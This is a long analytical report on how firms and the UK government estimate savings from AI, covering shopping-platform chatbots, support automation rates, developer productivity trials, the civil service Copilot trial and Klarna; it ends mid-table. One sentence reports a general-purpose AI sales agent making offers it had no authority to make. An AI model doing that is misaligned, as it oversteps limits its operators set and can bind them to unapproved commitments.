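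*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven randomised experiments at a large cross-border shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought had the largest effect, raising sales by 16.3 percent. AI-written product descriptions and better interpretation of search queries each added roughly 2 to 3 percent, and AI-written titles for Google advertisements had no detectable effect. Return rates and customer ratings did not get worse. Together, the four applications that increased sales were worth about $5 per consumer a year.

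Hardly any of this is a saving on staff. The platform reserved its human agents for problems after a sale, so shoppers in the chatbot's control group received an automatic message saying that no customer service was available. The platform could calculate how many people it would need to hold the chatbot's conversations and announce that AI was doing the work of that many staff, but it had chosen not to hire anyone for that work. The $5 is extra sales, not profit. If the platform kept 10 cents of each extra dollar in sales, it would earn 50 cents per consumer, before paying for the AI.

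In another experiment, English-speaking agents in the Philippines received real-time AI translation, which raised customers' reported satisfaction by 5.2 percent. The platform had already decided that native speakers for each market, who would have cost about three times as much, were too expensive. Without translation, it would realistically have used the same Filipino agents, so the benefit was better service at the same payroll rather than a saving on labor.

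### Replacement tests in 2026

Newer experiments use far more capable models, and some report costs. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a randomised test of a specialised AI sales agent, a conversation cost 6 cents with the agent and $3.40 with a human sales associate. Returns, cancellations and complaints stayed within set limits compared with those of visitors who had no agent. A second agent, built on a leading general-purpose model, cost 14 cents a conversation and made three offers it had no authority to make, while the specialised agent made none.

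A price 98 percent lower does not mean that the payroll falls by 98 percent. If a shop's staff used to talk to 1,000 online customers a month for $3,400, and its AI now talks to 20,000 for $1,200, the shop saves at most $2,200 a month. Multiplying 20,000 by the price difference of $3.34 would overstate the saving as $66,800. The shop may well sell more, but that is a separate gain, which it would have to measure against customers who had no agent.

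Customer support teams often report an automation rate, the share of conversations that end without a human. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), a conversation counts as automated if the AI is waiting for an answer and the customer never replies, so a customer who gives up in frustration raises the rate. If that customer writes again later, the message starts a new conversation. The study also tracks how many minutes operators actively work per customer, which is closer to a measure of cost. Operators graded the answers without knowing where they came from, and their grades showed no significant change in correctness.

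*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports both measures from one randomised test. Over eight days, a company compared a new support agent with its existing bot. Automation was 80.8 percent with the new agent and 63.3 percent with the old bot, and operators spent 30.4 percent less time per user. Customers were also less likely to come back within 48 hours (28.9 percent against 34.1 percent), which suggests that the new agent wasn't just turning them away. Expert reviewers found errors in 9.3 percent of its conversations, compared with 25.9 percent for the old bot.

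The two measures imply different savings. The share of conversations that reached a human fell from 36.7 to 19.2 percent, a drop of 48 percent, but operators' time fell by only 30 percent. If both figures cover the same customers, operators spent about a third longer on each remaining case, on average, presumably because the AI had resolved the easier ones. Valuing every newly automated conversation at the average cost of one handled by a human would overstate the labour saving by more than half.

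### How far the estimates reach

Most of these experiments were short. The shopping platform's test of AI-written marketing messages provided one day of data, and its other experiments lasted between a week and two months, so the figure of $5 a year is a projection. The interview study followed new employees for a month. Only the debt study followed customers for a year, and it found that borrowers skipped later payments, a harm that a one-month test would have missed.

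The firms volunteered, and a company whose AI has failed has less reason to let economists study it. Managers at the shopping platform chose to test the uses they thought most promising. Some researchers also had ties to the firms. Fang and Yuan consulted for the platform, one of their co-authors worked there, and Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the interview study ended. None of this makes the randomisation less sound, and the debt study shows that unflattering results do become public. But the average result of published experiments probably overstates what a typical firm saves.

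An experiment can also affect colleagues who are not part of it. When the Chinese lender improved its AI caller, collections in the first five days rose by 3 percentage points. On day 6, the human callers who took over collected about 2 points less, because borrowers who were easy to persuade had already paid. The remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero. If the lender had measured the two teams separately, the AI would have appeared to improve while the employees appeared to get worse. In the software firm's chat team, the gain could instead be understated. Agents who had used the tool for a few months stayed faster even when it was offline, so they had learned something from it. If they passed that on to colleagues without the tool, the 15 percent is too low.

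Even a well-designed experiment can have incomplete records. The software firm began with a small randomised trial of about 50 agents, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not know which agents were in the control group, so they had to compare the treated agents with everyone else. Some subcontractors also did not record whether chats were resolved, so the main productivity figure covers only part of the workforce. An outside auditor would have lacked the same information.

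The estimates also go out of date quickly. GPT-3 is several generations old. The lender's AI sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories and replied from prepared scripts in an obviously synthetic voice, so its results are a poor guide to how a 2026 voice model would perform. A firm can keep its estimates current by running a monthly lottery like the lender's, which sends a random share of cases to humans. Each month it can re-estimate how humans would have handled the AI's cases, and an auditor can check that the draw was random. The firm has to forgo the AI on the cases sent to humans and keep enough trained staff to handle them.

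Without such a reserve, the baseline itself becomes automated. The November 2026 support test compared a new AI with an old bot that already handled 63 percent of conversations, so its 30 percent is the saving from replacing the old bot. To calculate the saving compared with having no AI at all, someone would have to estimate how long human operators would spend on the easy queries, and the firm's recent logs contain few examples of humans answering them.

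## Software development, from faster coding to finished products

Software developers leave records almost as complete as a call centre's. Most teams keep their code on GitHub or a similar platform, which logs every change. A developer saves a small batch of edits as a commit and submits a finished piece of work as a pull request, which asks colleagues to review it. If they approve, the developer merges the change into the product. Now and then the team packages the merged changes as a release for users, some of whom may pay. So far AI has mostly sped up the first step, writing code, but the firm doesn't earn money until the release.

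### The early trials

The first version of GitHub Copilot suggested the next few lines of code as a developer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials of Copilot from 2022 and 2023, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Across 4,867 developers, using the tool raised completed pull requests by 26 percent. The standard error is 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 6 and 46 percent.

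The margin is wide partly because many developers ignored the tool. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of those with access signed up. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5 percent. By April, developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted them too, so Microsoft ended the trial early. A difference-in-differences analysis of the same three firms gives a gain of only 6 percent. Accenture had also abandoned a separate trial after a layoff affected 42 percent of the participants. Adding that trial's poor data lowers the combined estimate from 26 to 21 percent.

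In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how newer tools affected developers who knew their code well. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

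Suppose a task takes 10 hours by hand and 11.9 hours with AI. A developer who remembers the 11.9 hours correctly, and believes AI cut the time by 20 percent, must think the task would have taken 14.9 hours without it. At $100 an hour, the developer would sincerely report a saving of $300 on a task that cost the firm an extra $190. Timesheets cannot correct this mistake, because it lies entirely in the estimate of how long the task would have taken without AI.

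### When developers refuse to work without AI

Both trials tested tools that developers have since replaced. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for the new recruits (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

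The study ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also contributed. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents (programs that carry out a whole task on their own) at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

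For example, a developer might have eight tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9.5 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total time by a third, from 120 hours to 80. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured gain is only 5 percent.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and a design that assigns each developer to work either always or never with AI. The second design would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would put off even more of the keenest users and need more participants to detect the same effect. An employer, unlike METR, could order some staff to stop using AI, much as the Chinese lender sent a random share of its debts to human callers. But those staff could resign or use a chatbot at home. People who have not written code by hand for a year may also be slower at it than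 they were before AI, which would exaggerate the measured saving.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Firms without a control group can ask developers to estimate the gains from AI, but the answers depend on the question. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with it.

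These respondents were different people, and some may really have gained. But METR checked the seven who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of its questions about value. It could see published work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Self-reported time savings in office work can be overstated in the same way.

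Even an accurate speed figure can be misleading, because people choose different tasks once AI makes some of them faster. In a May 2026 note, METR imagines an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer therefore finishes 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day without AI, and 4 of each with it. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests.

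| What the comparison holds fixed | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old day's tasks | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| The value of the new day's work | 17.9 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| The new day's tasks | 24.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |

A firm that paid for eight hours of work can't have saved 16. Its largest cashable saving is the 3.2 hours of paid time it can cut if it keeps output the same. The other 12.8 hours in the bottom row come from 3.2 extra pull requests, which took 3.2 hours with AI and would have taken 16 by hand. The firm had never chosen to pay for that work when it took 16 hours. METR uses "Cadillac task" for work that is worth doing only because AI reduces the time it takes. METR estimated from transcripts that seven of its staff did their AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, but for this reason it called the result a soft upper bound on the real gain.

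### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Over the final year, the average active developer went from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month.

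It's less clear how much of this increase AI caused. He and colleagues' main difference-in-differences estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and reached everyone at once. Better models and automated code review may have contributed, but so may changes unrelated to AI. A stricter method, which compares AI users only with people who had not yet started, gives a gain of about 14 percent, barely distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think this is too low because the method treats the surge of early 2026 as something that would have happened without AI. The method also had few people left to compare with, since only 36 developers worked without AI after the last new model in the data.

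The saving depends almost entirely on which estimate is used. The table below assumes a developer costs $15,000 a month, an invented figure, and adds the $856 per developer that the company actually spent on Claude Code, its main AI tool, in April 2026.

| Output multiplied by | Pull requests a month without AI | "Saving" per developer per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 (stricter method) | 38.8 | $1,300 |
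| 1.46 (main estimate) | 30.3 | $6,000 |
| 2.09 (before and after) | 21.2 | $15,500 |

If pay and staffing had stayed the same, the company would be spending about $800 more per developer each month than in July 2025, when the AI bill was $42. Using the bottom row, it could still announce a saving larger than its entire developer payroll.

The calculation also assumes that a pull request in 2026 is worth as much as one in 2025. Developers could have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but they didn't. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers also worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues take this as evidence that people were doing more real work, but stress that it doesn't show what the extra code was worth.

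Mistakes also raise the count. To undo a faulty change, a developer submits another pull request, called a revert, so the faulty change, the revert and the corrected version count as three units of output for one finished piece of work. At this company, reverts became a slightly smaller share of the total, but each developer made about 1.4 times as many. The number of pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6 times, and the number that added features grew 2.1 times. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

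The code also has to be reviewed, and the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company coped mainly by having AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. If a human review takes half an hour, colleagues used to spend 9 hours a month reviewing one developer's output and now spend 15. They would spend 20 if humans still reviewed 89 percent of pull requests. The five-hour difference looks like an efficiency gain, but a count of merged pull requests would not show whether more faults reached customers as a result.

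### From code to customers

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gain through later stages of development, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They had the same difficulty finding people who don't use AI, so they matched each developer who adopted an AI tool to one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Anything else that changed during that year could therefore look like an effect of AI. But when they applied the method to two coding tools that don't use AI, they found very small effects, which suggests that this bias is modest.

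The next table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised. The last column converts each estimate into the number of developers who could produce what 100 used to produce.

| Measure of output | Multiplied by | Developers needed for the old output of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 6 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 36 |
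| Pull requests | 2.5 | 40 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 67 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 77 |

A firm that measured lines of code could claim that AI does the work of 94 people. One that measured releases could claim 23.

Human work is the likely reason for the shrinkage. Someone still has to review the code, test it, decide what to build and prepare the release. Demirer and colleagues describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. They estimate it at 0.25, close to the zero that would mean it can't be done at all. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights:

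Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Both inputs and output start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent, because the human work has not changed. A firm with this production process would gain little from paying for ever more code and a lot from speeding up its reviews.

Some of the shrinkage may come from the researchers' method, which averages percentage gains across individuals. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but their total output rises by just 11 percent. Less active developers gained more, so total commits rose by less than the 180 percent average. The figure for releases covers far fewer people, because most developers had made none beforehand. It also omits the newest tools, unsupervised agents. The researchers did not calculate an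 effect on releases for these agents because they can't publish software themselves, according to Eastwood's summary for MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*. A release also isn't a fixed unit, since a team might put twice as many features into each one.

The gain seems to disappear when measured by how much people use the software. Demirer and colleagues checked four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps became more common from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a larger share of them had almost no users. A developer who produces 17 times as much code still earns no revenue from it if nobody opens the app. Good apps may need more than three months to find users, though, and the comparison leaves out improvements to existing apps and the software that companies write for themselves, where much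 of the saving on staff would occur.

The gain in finished work can be much smaller than the gain in code and still be large. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all of them imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. The result depends heavily on the assumption about conciseness, because lines of code grew much faster than anything else in the GitHub data.

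### The AI bill

Suppliers measure the text a model processes in tokens, which are fragments about as long as a short word. An autocomplete tool used few tokens, but an agent that works for hours, rereading code and running tests, can use millions. At the company with the mandate to double output, spending per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026, even without counting one of its two AI tools.

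AI companies themselves spend far more. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day, according to Fortune (2026). By November the figure was $2,400, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Emberson, in an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month. The dollar figures are at list prices. OpenAI supplies itself, so its true cost is probably lower, but a customer would pay closer to the list price. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. If the customer's developers cost $180,000 a year each, a developer using that much AI would have to do the work of more than four people before the AI saved anything.

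Few firms spend anything like that, but some have badly misjudged what they would spend. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that Uber used up its AI budget in four months. If that budget was meant to last a year, Uber was spending at three times the planned rate, and any savings forecast that relied on it understated AI costs by the same factor. The article also reports that Amazon shut down a leaderboard of token use. Such a ranking rewards staff for raising the bill, whether or not they finish anything. An auditor can at least check the bill against the supplier's invoices, if there is a rule for dividing them between projects.

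### A rewrite and the imagined team

The baseline is weakest when nobody has done the job without AI. In a hypothetical example, one engineer uses AI to rewrite a large program in four months, at an AI cost of $100,000. The engineer estimates that without AI the job would have taken a whole team a year or two.

That estimate is the entire baseline. If "a whole team" means four people for one year at $180,000 each, the old way would have cost $720,000. If it means ten people for two years, it would have cost $3.6 million. The AI bill and four months of the engineer's pay come to $160,000, so the saving is somewhere between $560,000 and $3.4 million. The AI bill is the figure an outsider could most easily check, but a 50 percent error in it would change the saving by just $50,000.

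The engineer may well be right. People who have worked on large programs know that rewrites are slow, and the saving would still be substantial if the true figure were half the estimate. But the developers in METR's first trial misjudged tasks they had just finished, and nobody at this firm has done the rewrite by hand. The number of lines isn't much help in checking the estimate either, since AI tends to inflate it.

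The firm might also never have approved the rewrite at the old price, just as the shopping platform would not have paid for native speakers. In that case its baseline is zero, and it has spent $160,000 more than it otherwise would have, in return for whatever the new version is worth. Planning documents from before the project might show which case applies, for instance if they include a budget request for a rewrite by hand. The engineer's estimate doesn't help here because it covers only how long the work would have taken.

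## Office assistants in the British civil service

Nobody counts what a policy adviser gets done in a day of emails, meetings and briefings, as a call centre can count resolved issues or a software team can count merged changes. Firms that buy AI for this kind of work often ask their staff how much time it saves. The best-documented attempt to estimate financial savings from such answers comes from the British government. In autumn 2024 it gave 20,000 officials Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts emails, summarises meetings and searches files inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams.

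Firms buy the same product for the same tasks but publish much less about it. A company can announce the hours it has saved without publishing the survey. British departments have published their methods, response rates and some disappointing results, and parliamentary committees can ask how officials arrived at a figure. The main difference between a department and a firm is that a department has no sales, so any extra output doesn't appear as revenue.

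### Three ways of counting minutes

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the whole three-month trial in twelve organisations. Two of them also published their own evaluations, the Department for Business and Trade in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions in DWP (2026).

| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | DWP |
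|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Main evidence | 7,115 survey replies | 300 one-week diaries | 1,716 survey replies |
| Comparison with non-users | None | Small observed tests only | 2,535 survey replies |
| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | From −0.6 to 1.3 hours per task | 19 minutes a day |

The Government Digital Service asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with answers ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". It took the midpoint of each range, counted everything above an hour as 60 minutes, and got an average of 26 minutes. Users could not answer that Copilot had slowed them down, as AI did to the experienced programmers in METR's first trial.

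The UK government's press release *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* then applied the average to all 20,000 licence holders and announced a total saving equal to a year's work by 1,130 people. But only 36 percent of licence holders had answered the survey. If the others saved nothing, the average falls to about 9 minutes and the total to about 400 people. That assumption is too pessimistic, but some of the others clearly did save nothing. In a typical month, about a fifth of licence holders didn't use Copilot at all, while only 2 percent of survey respondents never used it. Adjusting for that difference alone reduces the average to about 21 minutes.

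The Department for Business and Trade asked staff to record how long individual tasks took with Copilot and how long they thought each would have taken without it. Staff also noted whether they had used the result and whether they would have done the task without Copilot. If they would not have done it, the department counted the time spent as a loss. Suppose an official spends half an hour using Copilot to make a slide image that they would not otherwise have made, and guesses that it would have taken three hours by hand. The task counts as a saving of 2.5 hours in the raw data and a loss of half an hour in the adjusted data.

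This correction changed the average result for generating an image from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of 0.5 hours. Multiplying the department's average for each kind of task by the number of those tasks suggests that the diarists saved about 24 minutes a day with the correction, compared with 56 without it. The corrected figure is close to the 26 minutes in the larger survey, but it depends on guesses about how long tasks would have taken without the assistant, and two-thirds of licence holders returned no diary.

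Microsoft's usage logs allow a rough check on the saving of 26 minutes a day. Licence holders at the department averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, so each action would have to save about 23 minutes. That is believable for summarising a long meeting but not for an email.

The department also watched eleven people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and had an analyst mark the results without knowing which were which. Copilot users summarised reports in 13 minutes instead of 42, and their summaries were better. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18, but the slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those made without Copilot. Their data analysis took longer and contained more mistakes. Writing an email took 7 minutes 30 seconds with Copilot and 7 minutes 43 seconds without. In the diaries, staff had put the saving at 0.2 hours per email, or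 about 12 minutes, which is longer than it took to write a whole email in the test. Only five or six people did each task and real emails can be harder, so the test can't show how large the true saving is, but it suggests that some of the diary estimates are far too high.

The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, although it had little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot said they had not noticed any improvement.

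### A comparison group, but no starting point

DWP had the most ambitious design. It asked users and non-users how much time they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information, and estimated an equation of this form:

Time on routine tasks = a + b × (has Copilot) + c × (personal characteristics) + error

The coefficient b is the gap between users and non-users of the same grade, age, job type and so on. DWP estimated the equation jointly with two others, for job satisfaction and for satisfaction with the quality of one's work. This method, called seemingly unrelated regression, allows for the possibility that someone who is unusually cheerful for reasons outside the equations may give high answers to several questions. It can make the estimates more precise, but it doesn't make users and non-users more alike.

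The groups differed most in their enthusiasm for AI, because licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. With controls for grade, age, job and health, the estimated saving was 11 minutes. Also controlling for interest in AI raised the estimate to 19 minutes. According to DWP, enthusiasts tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, so a fair comparison has to be with other enthusiasts.

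That may be right, but DWP did not survey anyone before the trial. It asked people in February and March 2025 how interested they had been at the start. A user who was lukewarm in October but likes Copilot by February may remember having been keen. The regression then compares that person with a non-user who really was keen and who, on DWP's theory, spends longer on emails for that reason, which would exaggerate the saving. The 95 percent confidence interval is 17 to 22 minutes with the extra control and 9 to 14 minutes without it. The two don't overlap, so the choice of controls matters more here than the sample size.

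DWP's 19 minutes is also an average across eight tasks, not a daily total. The estimated savings range from 9 minutes a day for summarising meetings to 26 for finding information, and together they come to 155 minutes, or a third of a normal working day. When DWP asked users directly, only 30 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Their answers average about 37 minutes when calculated the way the Government Digital Service calculated the average for its own survey. The estimate for the same department's staff is therefore 19, 37 or 155 minutes, depending on the question and the arithmetic, and the published 19 can't be compared with the 26 from the larger trial.

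### What the logs recorded

All three evaluations rely mainly on people's own estimates of their time use. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon and co-authors, 2025) used software logs instead. The six-month randomised experiment, run with Microsoft, covered about 6,000 workers at 56 firms.

About 40 percent of the workers with access to Copilot used it regularly. Workers with Copilot spent about half an hour less a week reading email and finished documents 12 percent faster. Their time in meetings didn't change detectably. A worker can get through email faster alone, but shortening a meeting requires the other people in it to agree.

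Half an hour a week is 6 minutes a day, whereas DWP's survey implied a saving of 25 minutes a day on writing emails alone. Reading and writing are different activities, and the workers were different, but a gap that wide is hard to explain unless the survey overstated the saving somewhat. The logs, however, can't show whether someone who spent less time on email also missed an important request.

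### From minutes to pounds

To convert the time saved into money, this report assumes 225 working days of 7.5 hours a year and a staff cost of £25 an hour, an invented round figure. Saving 26 minutes a day then amounts to 97.5 hours a year, or 13 working days, which matches the Government Digital Service's figure. At that rate, the time comes to £2,438 per person, or £48.8 million for 20,000 people. The licence has a list price of £277.20 a year, according to the technology news site Verdict, or £5.5 million for 20,000 people. The time saved appears to be worth almost nine times the price of the licence.

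| Source of the minutes | Minutes a day | Value of time per person | Value for 20,000, less licences | Change in spending if nothing is cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average | 26 | £2,438 | £43.2 million | £5.5 million more |
| Survey average, if non-respondents saved nothing | 9 | £867 | £11.8 million | £5.5 million more |
| Email reading in the logged experiment | 6 | £563 | £5.7 million | £5.5 million more |

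Saving 3 minutes a day would cover the cost of the licence if each minute saved were worth the wage paid for it. On that assumption, the dispute over whether staff save 26 minutes or 6 hardly affects the decision to buy, but it would greatly affect a tax or subsidy. The last column is the same in every row because the government pays its staff the same salaries however much time they save.

To turn the time saved into money, a department has to stop paying for something. In a team of 18, the 26 minutes saved by each of 17 people add up to about one working day, so in principle the department could cut the eighteenth post. That would save about £42,000 a year in pay, or £37,000 after the cost of the licences. But this works only if the other 17 can do the eighteenth person's work, which they can't if that person is the only one who understands pensions law. It is easier to cut overtime, since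 small amounts of saved time can shorten an evening's work, or to cancel an outside contract for minute-taking.

The trials had no such plan. At DWP, 89 percent of the users who saved time spent it on other work. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade said they used the time they saved for training or a lunchtime walk. If a firm had the same evidence and owed a 20 percent levy on the value of time saved, it would pay £9.8 million a year on a project that had so far raised its spending by £5.5 million.

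Even a service that reports lower costs may not be spending less overall. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), its guidance on making the case for technology projects, gives the example of Citizens Advice Scotland, a charity whose AI system cut annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000. The system also let advisers move from the contact centre to front-line work. If the saving includes their pay, the charity is still paying it under another heading.

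### The £45 billion estimate

The government often presents the Copilot trial alongside a much larger estimate that predates the trial's results. In January 2025, its *State of digital government review* estimated that fully digitising public services could bring over £45 billion a year in "unrealised savings and productivity benefits". About £36 billion would come from simplifying and automating work, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error.

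Officials produced the estimate by analysing the civil service, scaling the result up to the whole public sector and adding case studies, according to a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). The government also said in the answer that "a sizable proportion" of the benefits should be cashable, without giving a figure, and that it was still working out how much it would have to invest. When a member of the House of Lords asked again how much would be cashable and what the investment would cost, the government replied in May, also on Parallel Parliament, that the estimate was there "to highlight the value at stake". Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told a committee of MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess", according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*.

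The Treasury avoided budgeting for the estimated saving. Asked whether official forecasts included it, a Treasury minister, Livermore (2025), in *Electronic Government*, called it a "long-term" potential benefit and left the judgement to the independent Office for Budget Responsibility. His colleague Jones (2025), in *Public Sector*, gave a similar answer about its absence from the June 2025 spending plans. An estimate that a finance ministry won't include in its own budget would be a poor basis for a levy.

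The benefits framework of April 2026 estimates that AI could be worth £6.3 billion a year in the civil service alone, made up of £1.1 billion in lower costs and £5.2 billion in productivity gains. If the same proportions applied to the £45 billion, about £8 billion of it would be lower costs. The £6.3 billion estimate comes from a language model that processed 200,000 job descriptions, identified more than 1.5 million tasks and scored how far current AI tools could assist with or automate each one. Such scores can help a department decide where to run a trial, but they aren't based on observing anyone do the work. The framework also equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would value an hour of a civil servant's time at £1,000. At £25 an hour, £5.2 billion would equal about 208 million hours.

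Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, questioned the Copilot figure in March 2026. In the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), a letter to the civil service's chief operating officer, the committee's chair asked how the "curiously specific" 26 minutes had been calculated and whether the government had left out any groups or tasks. The chair also asked how saved time would turn into benefits and whether those would exceed the cost of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security, calling these bigger questions. The committee sent a copy to the head of the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. The science department answered on 23 March, in DSIT's *Letter from Permanent Secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Two weeks later, the benefits framework still included the claim that staff had "saved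 an average of 26 minutes per day" and the figure of 1,130 staff-years.

With better records, the civil service could have answered part of the committee's question. In December 2025 the Public Accounts Committee had pointed out that the civil service has no standard policy on recording how staff spend their time. Its systems can record this, but using them is optional. Many firms are in the same position with their office staff. If a tax inspector asked them how many hours each briefing took last year, they would have to estimate the figure after the fact.

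### What the freed time is worth

Defenders of the trials can fairly argue that the aim was never to cut spending. If officials use the time saved to check a decision twice or answer the public sooner, taxpayers get a better service for the same money, and this may be most of the benefit in a public service. The evidence for it so far is mostly opinion. At DWP, 73 percent of users said that Copilot had improved their work, and users rated their satisfaction with the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than non-users did. All these ratings came from staff rather than the people who received their work.

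Saved time can also be put to different uses. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026) describes research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, on AI that transcribes social workers' conversations. Social workers hoped to spend the saved time with families, but some managers implied that they might raise caseloads instead. Either use could be a gain, although heavier caseloads could also drive staff out of the profession. The hours saved are the same in both cases, so an evaluation would have to track caseloads, resignations and mistakes for a year or more.

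Shorter queues are easier to value. Under the benefits framework, the benefit to one applicant is the daily value of having the service multiplied by the fall in the average wait. Suppose a passport office with 100,000 applicants a year adopts Copilot, and its average wait falls from 15 days to 12. If having a passport a day sooner is worth £1, the benefit appears to be £300,000. But if the wait at a similar office without Copilot fell from 15 days to 14, only two of the three days are due to the AI, and the benefit is £200,000. The £1 is still a judgement, and doubling it doubles the estimated benefit.

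To measure quality, departments need independent markers. The Department for Business and Trade had an analyst score work without knowing who had used Copilot, a test that would be informative if it covered a few hundred ordinary briefings instead of the work of eleven volunteers. For decisions such as those on benefit claims, a department could compare how many it later has to correct when staff work with and without AI, and multiply the difference by the cost of correcting one.

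Each benefit should be counted only once. If the passport office's staff spend the 26 minutes they save on applications, those minutes produce the shorter queue. Adding the £200,000 for the shorter queue to the wage value of the same hours would count one improvement twice. The office's budget would still rise by the price of the licences.

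## Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

The Copilot trials measured the time staff saved, and no jobs were cut. Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, and Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, each made the stronger claim that a bot had taken over work its customer service staff used to do. Klarna has repeated the claim to investors for years. Commonwealth Bank used it to justify cutting 45 jobs, but reversed the cuts about a month later after a union challenged them.

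### What Klarna announced

Klarna launched an AI assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. A month later, it said in a press release (reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*) that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". Klarna expected the assistant to improve profit by $40 million that year.

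Klarna published more figures before and after it first sold shares to the public in September 2025. The Information's *Klarna's Measly AI Savings* quotes the prospectus for that sale. A report in the trade publication CX Dive (2025) covers Klarna's May 2025 results, and a later CX Dive report (2025) covers its November results.

| Date | Claim | Baseline | Period | AI costs deducted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
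| February 2024 | Work of 700 agents | Agents Klarna would otherwise need | First month | Not applicable |
| February 2024 | $40 million more profit | Budget for outside suppliers | Forecast for 2024 | Unclear |
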